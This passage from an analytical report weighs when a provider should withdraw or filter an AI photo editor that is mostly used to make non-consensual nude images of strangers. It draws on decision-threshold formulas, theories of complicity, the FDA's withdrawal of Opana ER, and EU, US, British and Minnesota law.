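Suppose an edit that undresses a stranger does ten times as much harm as an ordinary edit does good. If no misuse moves elsewhere and legitimate users have no substitute, the threshold p* is 1/11, or about 9%. If nine tenths of the misuse moves elsewhere, blocking a harmful request prevents only a tenth as much harm on average, and the threshold rises to 50%. The table gives the threshold for other values, assuming that legitimate users have no substitute.

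| Harm of one misuse | No displacement | Half moves elsewhere | Nine tenths moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to B | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 10 times B | 9% | 17% | 50% |
| 100 times B | 1% | 2% | 9% |

Majority misuse is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify withdrawing a feature. A feature with 10% misuse can be worth removing if the harm is severe, and one with 80% misuse can be worth keeping if the harm is mild and nearly all of it would continue through other tools.

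Doctors reason in the same way when deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a classic model in which a doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds a threshold. That threshold depends on how the benefit of treating a sick patient compares with the harm of treating a healthy one. Applied to a provider, the model would favor withdrawing a feature if the probability of misuse exceeds a threshold that depends on how the benefit of stopping misuse compares with the loss to honest users.

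The ratio of H to B is the hardest part to estimate. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on medical prediction models, describes the corresponding ratio as subjective, varying between doctors and between patients. A provider can at least work out what ratio its decision implies. If 60% of requests are misuse and the company leaves the editor alone, then, setting displacement and substitutes aside, it is acting as though undressing a stranger does less than two thirds as much harm as an ordinary edit does good, which few managers would be willing to put in writing.

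Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same thing twice, which happens when doctors define a disease by the same outcome they then weigh as its harm. The photo-editing company could make a similar mistake if only one fake nude in five reached anyone but the user who asked for it. It would discount the harm twice if it counted only the pictures that spread as misuse and then also lowered H because most fake nudes don't spread.

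### When a filter is better

Withdrawal can pass this test and still be a poor choice, because the test compares it only with doing nothing. Suppose that 600 of the photo editor's 1,000 daily requests are abusive, that users have no other tool to switch to, and that the company could install a filter that stops 90% of misuse and 5% of legitimate use. Compared with the filter, withdrawal would stop 60 more abusive requests a day, but also 380 more legitimate ones.

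| | Abusive requests stopped | Legitimate requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 540 | 20 |
| Withdrawal | 600 | 400 |

Withdrawal stops 60 more abusive requests than the filter, but it also blocks 380 more legitimate ones. The filter is better if H, the harm from an abusive request, is less than about 6.3 (380/60) times B, the benefit of a legitimate one.

The company would get the same answer by applying the threshold to the requests that the filter lets through. Misuse accounts for 60 of those 440 requests, or about 14%. If H is ten times B, the threshold is 9%, so the company should withdraw the editor even though the filter has reduced misuse.

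Withdrawal is harder to justify if blocked abuse moves elsewhere. If half of it did so under either measure, withdrawal would prevent only 30 more abusive pictures than the filter, and H would have to exceed about 12.7 times B to justify it. The case for withdrawal is stronger if the filter is less effective. If the filter stopped only 70% of misuse, withdrawal would be better once H exceeded about 2.1 times B.

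Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios. Their value ratio compares the total harm of misuse with the total benefit of legitimate use, and their targetedness ratio compares how much a measure reduces each. If the product is greater than 1, the measure does more good than harm. For withdrawal, this is the same test as above. But the measure with the highest product may not be the best. When H is ten times B, the filter scores 270 and withdrawal scores 15, yet withdrawal does more good overall because even a very precise measure can leave too much harm.

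Where misuse is rare but catastrophic, a targeted measure will often be better than withdrawing the feature. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who reversed the toxicity setting in MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program. Running on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxins within a few hours, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. For harm on that scale, p* could be one in a million or lower. Even so, Anderljung and Hazell suggest restricting drug-discovery models rather than giving them up. Developers would keep the models on their own servers, block highly toxic results, and let researchers who are working on countermeasures apply for access.

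### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up harms and benefits as though they all fell on one person. In medicine they often do, since the patient who may gain from a treatment also runs its risks. But the photo editor benefits some people and injures others, who never agreed to the risk. Even if a fake nude did 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary edit does good, the formula would favour keeping the editor once there were more than 1,000 ordinary edits for each fake. The woman in the picture could reasonably object that letting other people try out clothes in photos doesn't justify her humiliation.

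A provider could give extra weight to harm to people who, like her, haven't consented, just as Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients give extra weight to side effects they particularly mind. Doubling H from 10 to 20 times B would lower the threshold from 9% to about 5%. A stricter rule would be that no number of small benefits can justify knowingly exposing someone to a grave harm. That rule has some appeal, but it's hard to apply consistently, because any tool that edits photographs of people will eventually help one person abuse another.

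The company will also rarely know H. Because the expected harm is proportional to H, the company should use the probability-weighted average of H's possible values, not the most likely one. If there is a 90% chance that H equals B and a 10% chance that it is 100 times B, the average is 10.9 times B. This puts the threshold at about 8%, while the most likely value would put it at 50%.

An average can mislead in the other direction if the worst abusers are also the most determined. Suppose that of 100 abusive requests, 90 do one unit of harm each and ten do 91 units each, so the average is ten. Withdrawal stops 81 of the milder requests and none of the worst. Because displacement is only 19%, the formula gives the share of harm prevented as 81%, when the actual share is about 8%.

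### Complicity

Weighing outcomes isn't the only way to judge a provider. A company that knows its editor mostly undresses strangers, and keeps running it, seems to have joined in. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, sets out their conditions for being responsible for it. Applied to the photo editor, they give this argument:

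1. Someone is complicit in a wrong who voluntarily contributes to it and knows, or ought to know, that it is wrong and that the contribution helps.
2. Undressing a stranger in a photograph without consent is wrong, and the editor contributes by making the picture.
3. The usage data shows the provider that this is happening.
4. The provider could change or withdraw the editor and chooses not to.

The provider is therefore complicit, even if it doesn't want the pictures to exist. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their scheme, points out that someone can be to blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose.

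A provider that measures the misuse share in a random sample knows that it is helping abusers, even if it can't tell which requests are abusive. In Katz's example of an ordinary accomplice, a man draws a floor plan of a bank for someone he knows is planning to rob it. If he instead sold copies to ten people, knowing that six were robbers but not which six, he would still know that he was helping six robberies.

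The argument applies to harm a provider ought to know about, so it mostly doesn't reward companies for not looking. A provider that has received complaints, or has read about its own image tool in the newspapers, ought to count the misuse, and refusing to do so doesn't make it innocent. A provider that has had no warning has a better excuse.

The objection that the argument applies to almost everything is harder to answer. An email company knows that criminals use email, and it contributes to their crimes whether they send 1% of the messages or 60%. Lepora and Goodin can accept this because they think complicity comes in degrees, depending on factors such as how close the contribution is to the harm, how reversible it is and how often it happens. The photo editor does badly on all three because it makes the picture itself, nobody can take the picture back once the user has saved it, and this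 happens hundreds of times a day. Katz also notes that, on their account, a complicit act may still be right all things considered. Complicity therefore gives a provider a reason to act at any share of misuse, but it doesn't set a threshold. It is perhaps best understood as a reason to give more weight to harm the provider helps to cause than to equal harm it merely fails to prevent.

### Neutral tools and responsible users

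Musk wrote that users who made illegal content would face the consequences, which is close to an old view of technology. A hammer can build a house or crack a skull, and on this view only the person holding it is responsible.

The philosopher Joseph Pitt has argued that tools are value-neutral. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) and *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (Miller) both reconstruct his argument. Pitt holds that a tool can embody a moral value only if we can observe that value in it, and that we can't. The plans of a bridge, for example, show heights and materials but no moral values. He concludes that tools don't embody values.

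Miller replies that we can sometimes find a value in a tool's design. The tool embodies the value if it has features that a value-laden function requires and that have no other reasonable justification. DeepNude, the purpose-built undressing program, plausibly meets this test. The photo editor doesn't, because it also needs the ability to change clothes for edits involving coats and wedding dresses. Heyndels also considers what people do with a tool. If its designers meant well but most of its later uses are blameworthy, it may come to embody a different value from its original one. Usage data would then be evidence about which values the editor embodies.

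That probably puts too much weight on whether most requests are misuse. When the swimwear shop's script sent thousands of harmless requests, misuse fell below half of the total, but no fewer women were harmed, so the drop seems a poor reason to judge the editor more favorably.

A provider doesn't have to settle whether tools are neutral. The argument fails even if they are, because someone who supplies a neutral tool can still be responsible for what users do with it. A shopkeeper who sells a hammer to a man shouting threats against his neighbour bears some responsibility if the man attacks the neighbour with it. The company behind a hosted image editor has more control than the shopkeeper, since its own computers make every picture and it can stop them at any time.

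The technology think tank IEET quotes another philosopher, Morrow, whose milder version of neutrality attributes an invention's bad consequences to users' vicious preferences or their ignorance. Even if Morrow is right, a provider with usage data knows its users' preferences and has to plan for them. Users deserve blame for what they ask for, but the provider can deserve blame too.

### Fairness to legitimate users

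The owner of the swimwear shop has a different complaint.

1. The shop has done nothing wrong.
2. It is unfair to make people bear a burden because of what others have done.
3. Withdrawal makes the shop bear a burden because of what others have done.

Keeping the editor burdens the women in the pictures because of what others have done, and their burden is much heavier than the one the shop would bear if the company withdrew it. Keeping it therefore violates the second premise of the argument for pursuing the abusers and leaving the editor alone. Both choices burden innocent people, so fairness can't require the company to avoid burdening any of them.

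A provider can still choose the least burdensome measure that works, which may be a ban on a few identifiable abusers. Anderljung and Hazell observe that societies mostly deal with deliberate harm this way, by finding and punishing offenders, and that restrictions on everybody are the exception. Familiar exceptions include commercial drones, which have software that stops them at certain boundaries no matter who is flying them, and government restrictions on the ingredients of chemical weapons.

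Fairness also favors acting early, which is kinder to honest users as well as to victims. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI developers should respond to incidents, points out that customers depend more on a model the longer it is available. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta shut down its model Galactica after three days, before anyone had built much on them. A provider that acts late arguably owes the swimwear shop a refund and some help moving to another editor. It's harder to say that it owes notice, because abusers would also keep their access during the notice period.

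### "Someone else will supply it"

Governments that sell weapons to oppressive regimes often say that the buyers could get them elsewhere. When Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, remarked that they could have bought it from the United States. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument. A provider could use it as follows:

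1. If the company withdraws the editor, abusers will make the same pictures with another tool.
2. The women in the pictures will then be no better off.
3. It isn't wrong to do something that leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Keeping the editor would then not be wrong. In the formula, the first premise sets d at 1, which raises the threshold to 100%.

A provider seldom has evidence that the same harm would happen without its product. Christensen argues that an arms seller should presume that a sale makes a difference, because customers don't normally choose a supplier that has no advantage in price or quality. Similarly, people who use a photo editor to undress strangers in pictures probably find it cheaper, easier or better than the alternatives, and some of them would give up without it. An extra supplier can also increase the total harm. In Christensen's example,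 competition between arms firms lowers prices, so a regime can afford more weapons.

The argument is also weak because tools that can replace the editor for abusers can probably replace it for the swimwear shop too. If nine tenths of both kinds of use can move to other tools, the two effects cancel out, and the threshold returns to 9% when H is ten times B.

However, displacement can do more damage than the formula allows for. Abusers might move to a site that keeps no logs and publishes everything. If 90% of them moved and each picture then did 20% more harm, withdrawal would increase total harm by 8%.

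The third premise is doubtful too. Christensen cites the philosopher Victor Tadros's case of a soldier who is about to kill a villager and offers a traveller jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, but accepting the offer is surely wrong. A provider's position is less stark, because it foresees the harm but doesn't intend it, but it would still profit from other people's readiness to hurt the same women.

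Katz argues that someone can contribute to a harm without changing the outcome. Suppose 10,000 strangers each throw a rock at a man, and all the rocks hit him at once. Ten would have killed him, so no single throw changed the outcome, but every thrower helped to kill him. Katz doubts that contributing in this way is enough to condemn a shopper whose purchase is one of a million. An image editor that makes an entire fake nude contributes far more than that shopper.

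Christensen replies that a supplier can add a harm that wouldn't otherwise have existed. Victims may reasonably take a sale as a sign that the seller doesn't care what happens to them, and that insult also harms them. A woman might feel insulted if she learned that a well-known company had seen the figures and left its editor running. This harm is real, but it's probably small compared with the harm from the picture itself, and it depends on her finding out.

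Christensen also distinguishes sellers who would stop if their sales made a difference from those who would sell regardless. This suggests that a provider that sincerely relies on this argument should be able to say how low displacement would have to be for it to withdraw the feature. The argument influences AI companies. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it judged a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

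### How the American drug regulator weighed abuse

Drug regulators have weighed abuse against legitimate use. On 8 June 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked Endo Pharmaceuticals to stop selling reformulated Opana ER, an opioid painkiller. The FDA (2017) said this was the first time it had taken steps to remove an opioid from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse.

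The agency had approved the drug in 2006 for people whose pain required treatment around the clock. In 2012, Endo replaced the tablets with a version meant to be harder to snort or inject, which was roughly equivalent to adding a filter. But later data showed that abuse had shifted from snorting to injecting, which the FDA linked to a serious outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C and to cases of a dangerous blood disorder. In the formula, the new tablets raised H, whatever their effect on p. A filter on a photo editor could also raise H if users who could no longer ask for nudity asked for something more degrading.

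The FDA's reason was that the drug's benefits might no longer outweigh its risks, including the risks of abuse. A panel of independent experts had voted 18 to 8 in March that they no longer did. The FDA gave no misuse share in its announcement and didn't claim that most users were abusing the drug. A small minority could be enough to justify withdrawal. In an invented example, each abuse does ten times as much harm as an ordinary dose does good. If the drug were withdrawn, half of the abuse would move to something equally harmful, and nine in ten patients could switch to another painkiller. The threshold for withdrawal would then be a misuse share of 2%.

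Displacement was a reasonable worry. *Advances in Achieving Opioid Analgesia Without Side Effects*, a review of opioid research, reports that people responded to abuse-resistant painkillers by taking higher doses or switching to drugs such as heroin or fentanyl. The review covers these painkillers in general, so it doesn't show how many Opana ER users responded this way.

The decision was also slow. Tennessee's health department issued an alert in August 2012 about a blood disorder among people who had injected the new tablets, and the FDA issued its own statement that October, according to *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenic Purpura (TTP)–Like Illness Associated with Intravenous Opana ER Abuse*. The FDA asked Endo to withdraw the tablets more than four and a half years later. Endo agreed within a month, as Brennan (2017) reported in *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request*.

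Unlike an AI provider, the FDA had no sales to protect, and it intended to withdraw its approval if Endo refused to stop selling Opana ER. Two other differences make the case for withdrawing a mostly abused image editor stronger than the case against the painkiller was. People who injected Opana ER mainly endangered themselves and those they shared needles with, whereas nudification injures people who took no part in it. Relief from severe pain is also worth far more than the ability to change someone's clothes in a photograph.

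### Setting a threshold in advance

Delays like that are a good reason for a company to choose its threshold for withdrawal before launch, when it doesn't yet know how much money the misuse will bring in. Its staff can then act faster, and outsiders can check whether it kept its word. Payment networks already apply numerical limits to merchants.

AI companies publish thresholds for what a model can do, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a share of misuse at which it would withdraw a feature. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with a "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and it requires safeguards even during development for a "Critical" capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic and systemic risks as Californian and EU law define them, and Anthropic's *Responsible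 Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers catastrophic risks. OpenAI's thresholds may change, since the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Fortune reported that OpenAI would monitor how people used its released models for violations of its terms. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, treats misuse of hosted models as relatively low-stakes, partly because a company can withdraw a model that is "clearly misused". This is more reassuring if someone has defined "clearly misused" in advance.

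A company needs different limits for different harms, because the thresholds in the first table run from 1% to 91%. It should also limit the number of victims as well as the misuse share, because added harmless traffic can bring the share back under a limit, as the swimwear shop's script showed. If the limit were public and the shutdown automatic, a rival could flood the feature with abusive requests to take it offline.

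Limits also go out of date. When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February, it said it had learned about the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits over two years. By 29 April, it had reached version 3.2. Revising a policy is sensible, but a company isn't much constrained by a limit it can rewrite in the same week it crosses it.

*Deployment Corrections* recommends combining automatic triggers with human judgment. Automatic triggers suit failures that spread quickly and commitments that a company wants to be sure of keeping. People should decide when the thresholds miss a problem or the case needs careful thought. For the photo editor, crossing the limit could automatically suspend the feature, and staff would then have a fixed number of days to decide whether to withdraw it.

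### Suspending a feature and bringing it back

A suspension is useful when the evidence is poor and the harm is continuing. If the company thinks the share of misuse is equally likely to be 5% or 60%, the expected share is 32.5%. With H at five times B, the threshold is about 17%, so the company should switch the editor off and measure the actual share. If it is 5%, the editor can be back in two days.

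A short suspension harms honest users less than the formula predicts, because many of them can wait. The swimwear shop can publish its catalogue on Thursday instead of Tuesday, so waiting serves it much as another tool would. Abusers can wait too, so a suspension prevents little in the long run unless the company fixes the editor before restoring it. But even a short suspension can matter, because abusive images accumulate quickly and are very hard to remove once they have spread. Even by the lowest estimate, and ignoring displacement, suspending the editor for one day during the Grok surge would have prevented about 200,000 sexualised images of women.

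The company needs evidence that the fix works before it restores the feature, but it gets no new usage data while the feature is off. Stored requests can show whether a filter would have caught past abuse, but not whether it would withstand people trying to get round it. *Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which a developer withdraws its model after attackers defeat the filters. The developer considers keeping the model open to approved customers, but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Before restoring access, it trains its defences against the new attacks and tests them, possibly with outside experts certifying the result.

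The threshold gives the company a testable condition for reopening the photo editor. A filter that stopped 90% of misuse left a misuse share of about 14%, which is too high if H is ten times B. One that stopped 94% would bring the share just under the 9% threshold. The company could keep the editor closed until a filter stopped 94% of misuse by testers who were paid to beat it. It could then reopen the editor to a tenth of its users, keep measuring the misuse share, and close the editor again if the share rose above 9%.

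## How the law treats a tool that is mostly misused

A provider can decide how much misuse would lead it to withdraw a feature, but it also has to obey the law, which rarely sets such a limit. Many legal tests depend on what the maker built or advertised the tool to do. Others depend on whether the maker should have foreseen the misuse, or on what it knew about its users. Only a few consider how people actually use the tool, and those seldom set a numerical limit.

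Suppose the photo editor receives 10,000 requests in a month and 6,000 of them are misuse. Of those, 2,000 would show a real person realistically naked, and 4,000 would put a stranger in underwear or a bikini. The company has never advertised the editor for this, but plain requests work and there is no filter. Its staff have counted the requests, so it knows these figures.

### The EU ban on nudification systems

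*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) to the practices prohibited by Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, made without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

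A provider can break the ban in two ways. The first is by offering a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. Under the AI Act, intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so the photo editor would probably not break the ban in this way.

The other situation has two conditions. First, the system's design or abilities must make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Second, the system must lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and "to correct observed or reported misuse". An inspector could check the first condition without usage data by typing the same plain request 20 times and seeing how often a nude comes back. The editor would meet the first condition, and it would also meet the second because it has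 no filter.

The share of misuse therefore doesn't determine whether the editor is legal. It would be illegal even if only 2% of requests asked for nudes, because the outcome would be just as foreseeable and reproducible. But the usage data still matters, because the company has a duty to correct misuse it observes. Once staff have counted 2,000 requests for nudes, the company has observed the misuse and would struggle to argue that it can meet this duty by doing nothing.

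Article 5 doesn't define "reasonable and adequate", a weakness in a rule with such large fines. Recital 12, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, helps a little. It describes measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Its examples include filters, refusal training, usage restrictions and abuse detection. But a filter that stopped 90% of requests for nudes would still let through 200 a month. That might be a sufficient reduction under the recital, though it's doubtful that it would "reliably prevent" the outcome, as the article requires.

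The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027 (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). Until it adopts a final version, providers have to work out for themselves how good a filter must be.

The ban is narrower than many people's idea of nudification. Recital 12 excludes realistic pictures of partly naked people if no intimate parts show, so most of the editor's 4,000 underwear and bikini requests would fall outside the ban, as would many of the pictures that outside groups counted during the Grok surge. The recital also protects try-on tools, which would reassure the swimwear shop. A company preparing for the ban should therefore count requests that meet the legal definition separately from those that only break its own rules.

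Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that the ban also covers anyone who uses an app for nudification. That claim is probably too broad, because the ban on use applies to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses such an app on a classmate's photo would usually fall under criminal law instead.

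For most companies, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. If the photo-editing company had a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine would be €140,000. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

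NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December. Enforcement had begun only a day earlier, so it was too soon to judge the law's effect. The Commission had meanwhile asked Google, Apple and Meta how such apps reach people through their services.

### Copyright law and the video recorder

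For over 40 years, American courts have been deciding when the maker of a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable for what its users do, mostly in copyright cases. These cases wouldn't decide most nudification claims, but they contain the fullest legal discussion of how a high share of misuse affects the maker's liability.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), two film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax recorder to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony, holding that selling copying equipment is lawful if the equipment is merely "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Most people recorded a programme to watch it later, which the Court considered fair use. The Court did not specify how much lawful use was enough.

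Napster, a music-sharing service, lost in 2001 even though the appeals court was wary of judging it by the proportion of infringing use. The trial judge had found that as much as 87% of the files on Napster might be copyrighted. The appeals court objected that the judge had considered only the system's current uses, not its potential ones. It still held that Napster was probably liable, because the company knew of specific infringing files, could have blocked them, and didn't. Napster later told the trial judge that its filter could block 99.4% of the files that copyright owners had identified, and the judge said that wasn't good enough.

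*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned file-sharing software that worked without Napster's central index. The studios' expert estimated that about 90% of the files available were copyrighted. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Grokster, holding that a company is liable if it distributes a tool with the aim of promoting infringement, which lawyers call inducement. The ruling did not rest on the 90% estimate. Grokster had courted Napster's former users, had not tried to filter out copyrighted files, and earned more from advertising as use of the software grew. The Court added that a failure to filter would not be enough to establish liability without other evidence of intent.

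Six of the nine justices did discuss the 90% misuse figure, and they split evenly. Justice Breyer and two others thought 10% lawful use was enough, because copyright owners had authorised only about 9% of the recordings in *Sony*. Justice Ginsburg and two others thought the evidence of lawful use was too weak. More than 20 years after *Sony*, the Court had no majority on whether a tool with 90% misuse passed the test from that case.

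Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, as the third landmark in this line of cases. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices about customers sharing music illegally, and Cox had kept many of those customers connected. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

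The Supreme Court sided with Cox, holding that a company isn't liable "for merely providing a service to the general public with knowledge" that some people will infringe (quoted in Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). Contributory infringement requires intent, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that intent can be shown only if the company induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither, because internet access has substantial lawful uses (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*).

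All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, rejected the majority's reasoning. She wrote that it "needlessly curtails secondary liability", according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026). She would have ruled for Cox on the narrower ground that the facts didn't show the necessary intent.

Under *Cox*, the photo editor's 60% misuse would matter only as evidence that the company had tailored the editor for abuse. It would be weak evidence, since 4,000 requests a month are legitimate. If 99.9% of requests were abusive, a court could more easily infer that the editor had no substantial lawful use.

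The rules on secondary liability might not protect the company, because a court could decide that it is itself a maker of the harmful picture and not just someone who helped. Cox carried data that its customers chose to send, whereas the photo editor makes the picture on the company's own computers.

### Knowing about a crime without intending it

The Supreme Court had taken a similar approach in a terrorism case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). After a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, relatives of a victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies had aided the Islamic State group because they knew it used their platforms and did too little to stop it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in the wrong, and that the companies had offered the group nothing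 they didn't offer everyone else.

In that case, the group's supporters were a tiny share of billions of users. A company whose customers are mostly abusers is in a weaker legal position. The Court said a company could still be liable if it supplied routine services in an unusual way or sold especially dangerous goods, and it cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943). There, a mail-order drug company had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than the doctor's patients could have needed. The Court upheld the company's conspiracy conviction, partly because the size of the orders showed that it must have known about the illegal trade and had chosen to take part.

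In *Direct Sales*, the Court treated sales records, a simple form of usage data, as evidence of intent. The photo-editing company's count could also be evidence of intent, especially if managers had responded to it by offering bulk discounts. But the comparison is limited, because the drug company was dealing with one customer whose orders had no innocent explanation, while the photo editor has many users and 40% of their requests are harmless.

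### Tests based on a tool's main use

Since 1998, American law has also banned devices for getting around the digital locks that protect copyrighted works, such as the encryption on DVDs. A device is illegal if it meets any one of three conditions:

1. its maker designed or produced it primarily for getting around such locks;
2. it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that;
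3. its seller markets it for that purpose.

The first and third conditions concern the maker's aims. The second comes closest to measuring use, but it depends on the value of the lawful use, not the amount of misuse. If the same rule applied to nudification, the photo editor would probably pass because a real business like the swimwear shop pays for its lawful use, while an undressing app that a few people also used to remove red-eye from photos would probably fail.

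A test that simply banned tools people use mainly for abuse would give a different answer, and it would have to specify whether to count requests or users. The editor is mainly a tool for abuse if a court counts requests, but mainly a tool for ordinary editing if the court counts users and 10% of them send all 6,000 abusive requests. This problem doesn't arise under the Tennessee and Arkansas laws described earlier, because neither appears to require that most use be misuse.

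### The laws of Britain and Minnesota

Britain has separate offences for people who make fake intimate images and people who supply the tools. Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers anyone who intentionally creates such an image of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 added offences for toolmakers. The tool can be a program or a service, and both companies and individuals can commit the offence.

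Section 72 of the same Act, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, creates a related offence. It applies to anyone who makes or adapts a thing "for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or who supplies one, so liability depends on the tool's purpose. If the offence for adult images works the same way, the photo-editing company would be safe as long as it had built a general editor and not changed it. Retraining the model on its most popular requests could put the company at risk, because that might make the editor better at undressing people without anyone having planned it. A court would then have to decide whether the company had adapted the editor for that purpose.

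It isn't entirely clear when these offences took effect. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) wrote in May that the Act would take effect on 29 June, but the government's online text still marked the child-abuse offence as "prospective" in July. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, gives police guidance on the offences for adult images, which suggests they were in force by then or soon would be.

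Minnesota went further in May 2026 with a law that bars any site or app from letting users generate realistic fake nudes of a real, identifiable person. According to The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI's bid to block Minnesota's ban on nudify apps*, it was the first outright state ban on the technology. Only one of the 198 legislators who voted opposed it. As the article describes it, the law applies to any site or app that will make such an image, regardless of the provider's purpose or how much of the tool's use is misuse.

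xAI sued in July. It argued that the law punishes AI companies for helping people create "a substantial amount of protected speech", in a complaint quoted by MPR News (2026). The complaint included satirical pictures of President Trump and of Musk in scant clothing as examples of what the law might forbid. This is the swimwear shop's objection in constitutional form, and it has some force. A company that faces a fine for every nude its filter misses will probably block plenty of harmless pictures as well.

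In reply, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office relied on the rule that anyone challenging an entire law before it has been enforced must show that its unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones. So xAI must make roughly the same argument about the law that the film studios made about the video recorder, that the bad uses outweigh the good.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's AI nudification law on 4 September, so the state could fine companies while the case continued (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). The judge did not decide whether the law violates free speech, but found that xAI had not shown immediate, irreparable harm (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026), partly because the company had waited almost three months to sue (Minnesota Attorney General's Office,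 *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

CBS News' undated *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that an appeals court put the law on hold. The pause probably came after the September ruling, so a company shouldn't assume that Minnesota can enforce the ban now.

### One photo editor under each test

The table applies the tests to the photo editor, with 60% misuse, no filter and no advertising for abuse. The copyright cases, the terrorism cases and the ban on lock-breaking devices apply only by analogy.

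| Test | What decides it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban, intended purpose | The provider's instructions, advertising and documents | Passes |
| EU ban, foreseeable outcome | Whether plain requests produce nudes, and the safeguards | Fails |
| *Sony* | Whether substantial lawful use is possible | Passes |
| Napster | Knowledge of specific violations, and the power to block them | Fails if the company can identify the abusive requests |
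| *Grokster* | Efforts to promote the misuse | Passes |
| *Cox* | Inducement, or a service tailored to misuse | Passes |
| *Taamneh* | Culpable participation | Probably passes |
| Ban on lock-breaking devices | Design, marketing and the value of other uses | Passes |
| A "mainly used for abuse" test | The misuse share | Fails by requests, may pass by users |
| British offences | Probably whether the company made or adapted it for the purpose | Probably passes |
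| Minnesota | Whether users can make the picture | Fails, if the law is in force |

If the company installed an excellent filter, the editor would probably pass the EU test and come much closer to complying in Minnesota. If the company instead advertised the editor with a picture of a woman whose clothes were dissolving, the editor would fail nearly every test in the table, even if misuse fell to 5% of requests. If misuse fell from 60% to 40% and nothing else changed, only the result of the "mainly used for abuse" test would be different.

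The company therefore can't tell from the 60% figure whether it is breaking the law. It has to know what it has promised its customers, whether plain requests produce nudes, and how well its filter works.

### Whether the law rewards a provider for not looking

A company that responds to these cases by not counting misuse may not be any safer. Napster seems to have had a similar idea. A document by its co-founder Sean Parker mentioned the need to "remain ignorant" of users' real names and internet addresses because they were exchanging pirated music, and the courts treated the document as proof that the company knew about the piracy.

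Another file-sharing service, Aimster, encrypted its users' traffic and then argued that it couldn't know what they were sharing. In 2003 an appeals court rejected the argument, reasoning that someone who strongly suspects wrongdoing and takes steps to avoid confirming it is as guilty as someone who knows. This rule against *wilful blindness* applies to a company that deletes its logs after receiving many complaints. It is much less likely to apply to one that never kept logs and received no warning. The rule must also be applied carefully, because encryption and short retention periods protect honest users' privacy, and many companies adopt them for that reason.

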